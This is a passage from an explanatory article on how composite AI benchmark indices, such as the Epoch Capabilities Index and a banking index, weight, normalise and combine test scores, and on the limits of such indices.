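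The formula gives more weight to tests that are useful for ranking, which may not be the tests that matter to a bank. Hudson acknowledges that a compliance test with few published results would get little weight. The leading models may also score close together on a test because they all do badly on it. That test would have little effect on the ranking, but a bank would want to know about the poor scores before using any of the models.

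### Putting scores on one scale

Scores vary more on some tests than on others. Hudson notes that the strongest models score between 50% and 80% on GPQA, while scores on HumanEval, a coding test, run from 40% to 99%. In a plain average, the test with the wider spread has more influence on the ranking, even though both have the same weight.

One way to make test scores comparable is to subtract each test's average and divide by its standard deviation, as Zhu did before looking for hidden abilities behind the scores. Every test then has the same spread, but a model's score depends on which other models are in the sample. Hudson instead treats every benchmark as a series of matches between pairs of models and computes an Elo rating from the wins and losses. This avoids comparing percentages across tests, but a win by one point counts as much as a win by thirty.

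The choice of scale can also change how much a test counts toward the index. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.05 on this scale, which at a weight of 15% adds 0.75 points to the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same gain would add 1.5 points, even though the official weight would still be 15%.

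The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method from school testing, where students may sit different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and its slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes.

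| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together from all available scores, then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

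Hong notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the two current leaders. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, and Epoch AI reported six days later that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with most scores, but the intervals are often too wide to rank models with similar scores. In its summer 2026 figures, Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8), Claude Opus 5 has 161.6 (158.9 to 164.7) and GPT-5.6 Sol has 161.1 (158.7 to 164.4). These intervals overlap, so the true order of the three models could easily be different.

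### Models with missing scores

Suppose model C scores 90 on recognition and 90 on calculation but has no summarisation score. Averaging the available scores gives 90, which puts C far ahead of A and B, while counting the missing score as zero gives 60, which puts it last. Excluding C, as Zhu's main analysis did with incomplete models, avoids both errors but leaves fewer models in the table.

Averaging the available scores is especially risky if developers choose which results to publish, because they are more likely to leave out bad ones. Hudson compares two models only on benchmarks where both have scores, which removes part of the problem, but a developer can still avoid a likely loss by not reporting the score.

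The ECI formula handles missing scores by using the difficulty of the tests that a model did take. If a model scores 39% on WeirdML and has never taken ARC-AGI, its capability is probably around 140, and the formula predicts a score of about 25% on ARC-AGI. One score is weak evidence, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores outside that range give little information about a model's capability.

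Combining scores into one number works only to the extent that a single capability explains them, which factor analysis tries to determine. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example where one capability doesn't fully explain the scores. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index at the time, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software benchmarks alone, with 167 to 164. If Fable 5.1 had taken only software tests, the formula would have overstated its overall capability.

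Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so it has fewer gaps, but a model may still refuse to answer. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some prompts to Claude Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators could either count a refusal as a failure or send the prompt to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and use its answer. Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on about 8% of tasks, so the 60 points in June are a combined score for the two models. The score fairly measures what a customer with the same arrangement would get, but not the performance of Fable 5 alone.

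### Mixtures inside a single test

Giving two benchmarks equal weight in an index doesn't control how much each subject counts, because every benchmark is a mixture of subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks, with labels for subject, skill and cultural setting. A small language model assigned these labels and got the subject right 87% of the time on a test set with known labels.

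Three collections that people use to measure general ability differ in their mix of subjects. Questions on the humanities and social sciences made up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between two models' answers, but more than half of both MixEval and MMLU. MMLU's Korean counterpart, KMMLU, consists mostly of science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions (76.1%). A model that does worse on KMMLU than on MMLU may be weaker in Korean or in science, and the two total scores aren't enough to tell which.

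The mixture affects rankings too. Among 15 open models, 29.5% of pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. The researchers also drew 1,000-question tests from the same pool in four mixtures, and a model's English score changed by 3.4 points on average between mixtures. That is enough to reorder models with similar scores but not to make a weak model look strong. When the researchers selected questions for a legal chatbot, the two leading models swapped places. The researchers compared only test scores, so they don't know which of the two would make the better legal chatbot.

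A subject with many more questions than the others can also dominate a test's average. Suppose 80 of 100 science questions concern biology and 20 concern physics. A model that gets 90% of the biology questions and 40% of the physics questions right scores 80, while a model that gets 75% right in both subjects scores 75. If the subjects counted equally, the second model would win by 75 to 65. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, found that in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, biology outweighs physics, chemistry and geography in this way.

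One proposal is to report a second number, Harmony, along with accuracy. The method sorts a benchmark's questions into groups that a model responds to similarly and measures the model's accuracy in each group. Harmony runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the groups are of similar size and the accuracies are close to the average. If the three expense tests were equally large groups, model B would have a Harmony of 1 and model A about 0.63, even though their arithmetic means are equal.

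However, Harmony can miss large gaps between groups because it compares them only by their distance from the average. If two groups of equal size score 90% and 50%, each is 20 points from the average and Harmony is exactly 1. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the same percentages as an example of an average that describes neither group. Harmony is more useful with many groups, but a reader would still do better to look at the group scores.

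They also removed questions that were too similar from 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high Harmony but changed significantly on those with low Harmony. The design explains part of this difference, because they removed as few as 5% of the questions from the most even benchmarks and up to half from the least even ones.

### Failures to combine skills

An index of narrow tests can't show a failure to combine skills, whichever rule it uses, because models with the same separate scores get the same result. If another model also scored 70, 70 and 70 but completed 10% of expense reports, compared with B's 34%, the arithmetic mean, geometric mean and minimum would still be 70 for both. The geometric mean penalises a low score on one test, but it doesn't measure whether a model forgets the overspend when it writes the note.

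Adding whole tasks to the index helps, but averaging dilutes their effect. If a whole-task benchmark has a weight of 15%, a 20-point drop on it lowers the total by 3 points, and a 12-point gain on tests with a combined weight of 25% cancels that drop. AA-Briefcase also doesn't measure how an agent's early mistakes affect its later work. Its tasks belong to projects that run over several simulated weeks, but the agent does each task in a separate run, and later tasks may start from standard files that every model receives.

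An index also shows where a model stands but not whether its work is good enough. In Hong's trial, the two models with the highest ECI scores were among those that failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on each benchmark.

Indices are more useful for following progress over long periods, because no single benchmark lasts long enough. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may share no informative test, but the ECI can connect them through models that took tests from both periods. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering.

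Composite scores are also a cheap way to narrow a long list of models, since a simple average of other benchmarks predicted much of the variation in Zhu's economic benchmarks. Hudson recommends the banking index only for this preliminary stage. A bank would still have to run its own security, legal and risk reviews on any model it wanted to use. Testing all 288 models on internal work would cost far more than testing a few.
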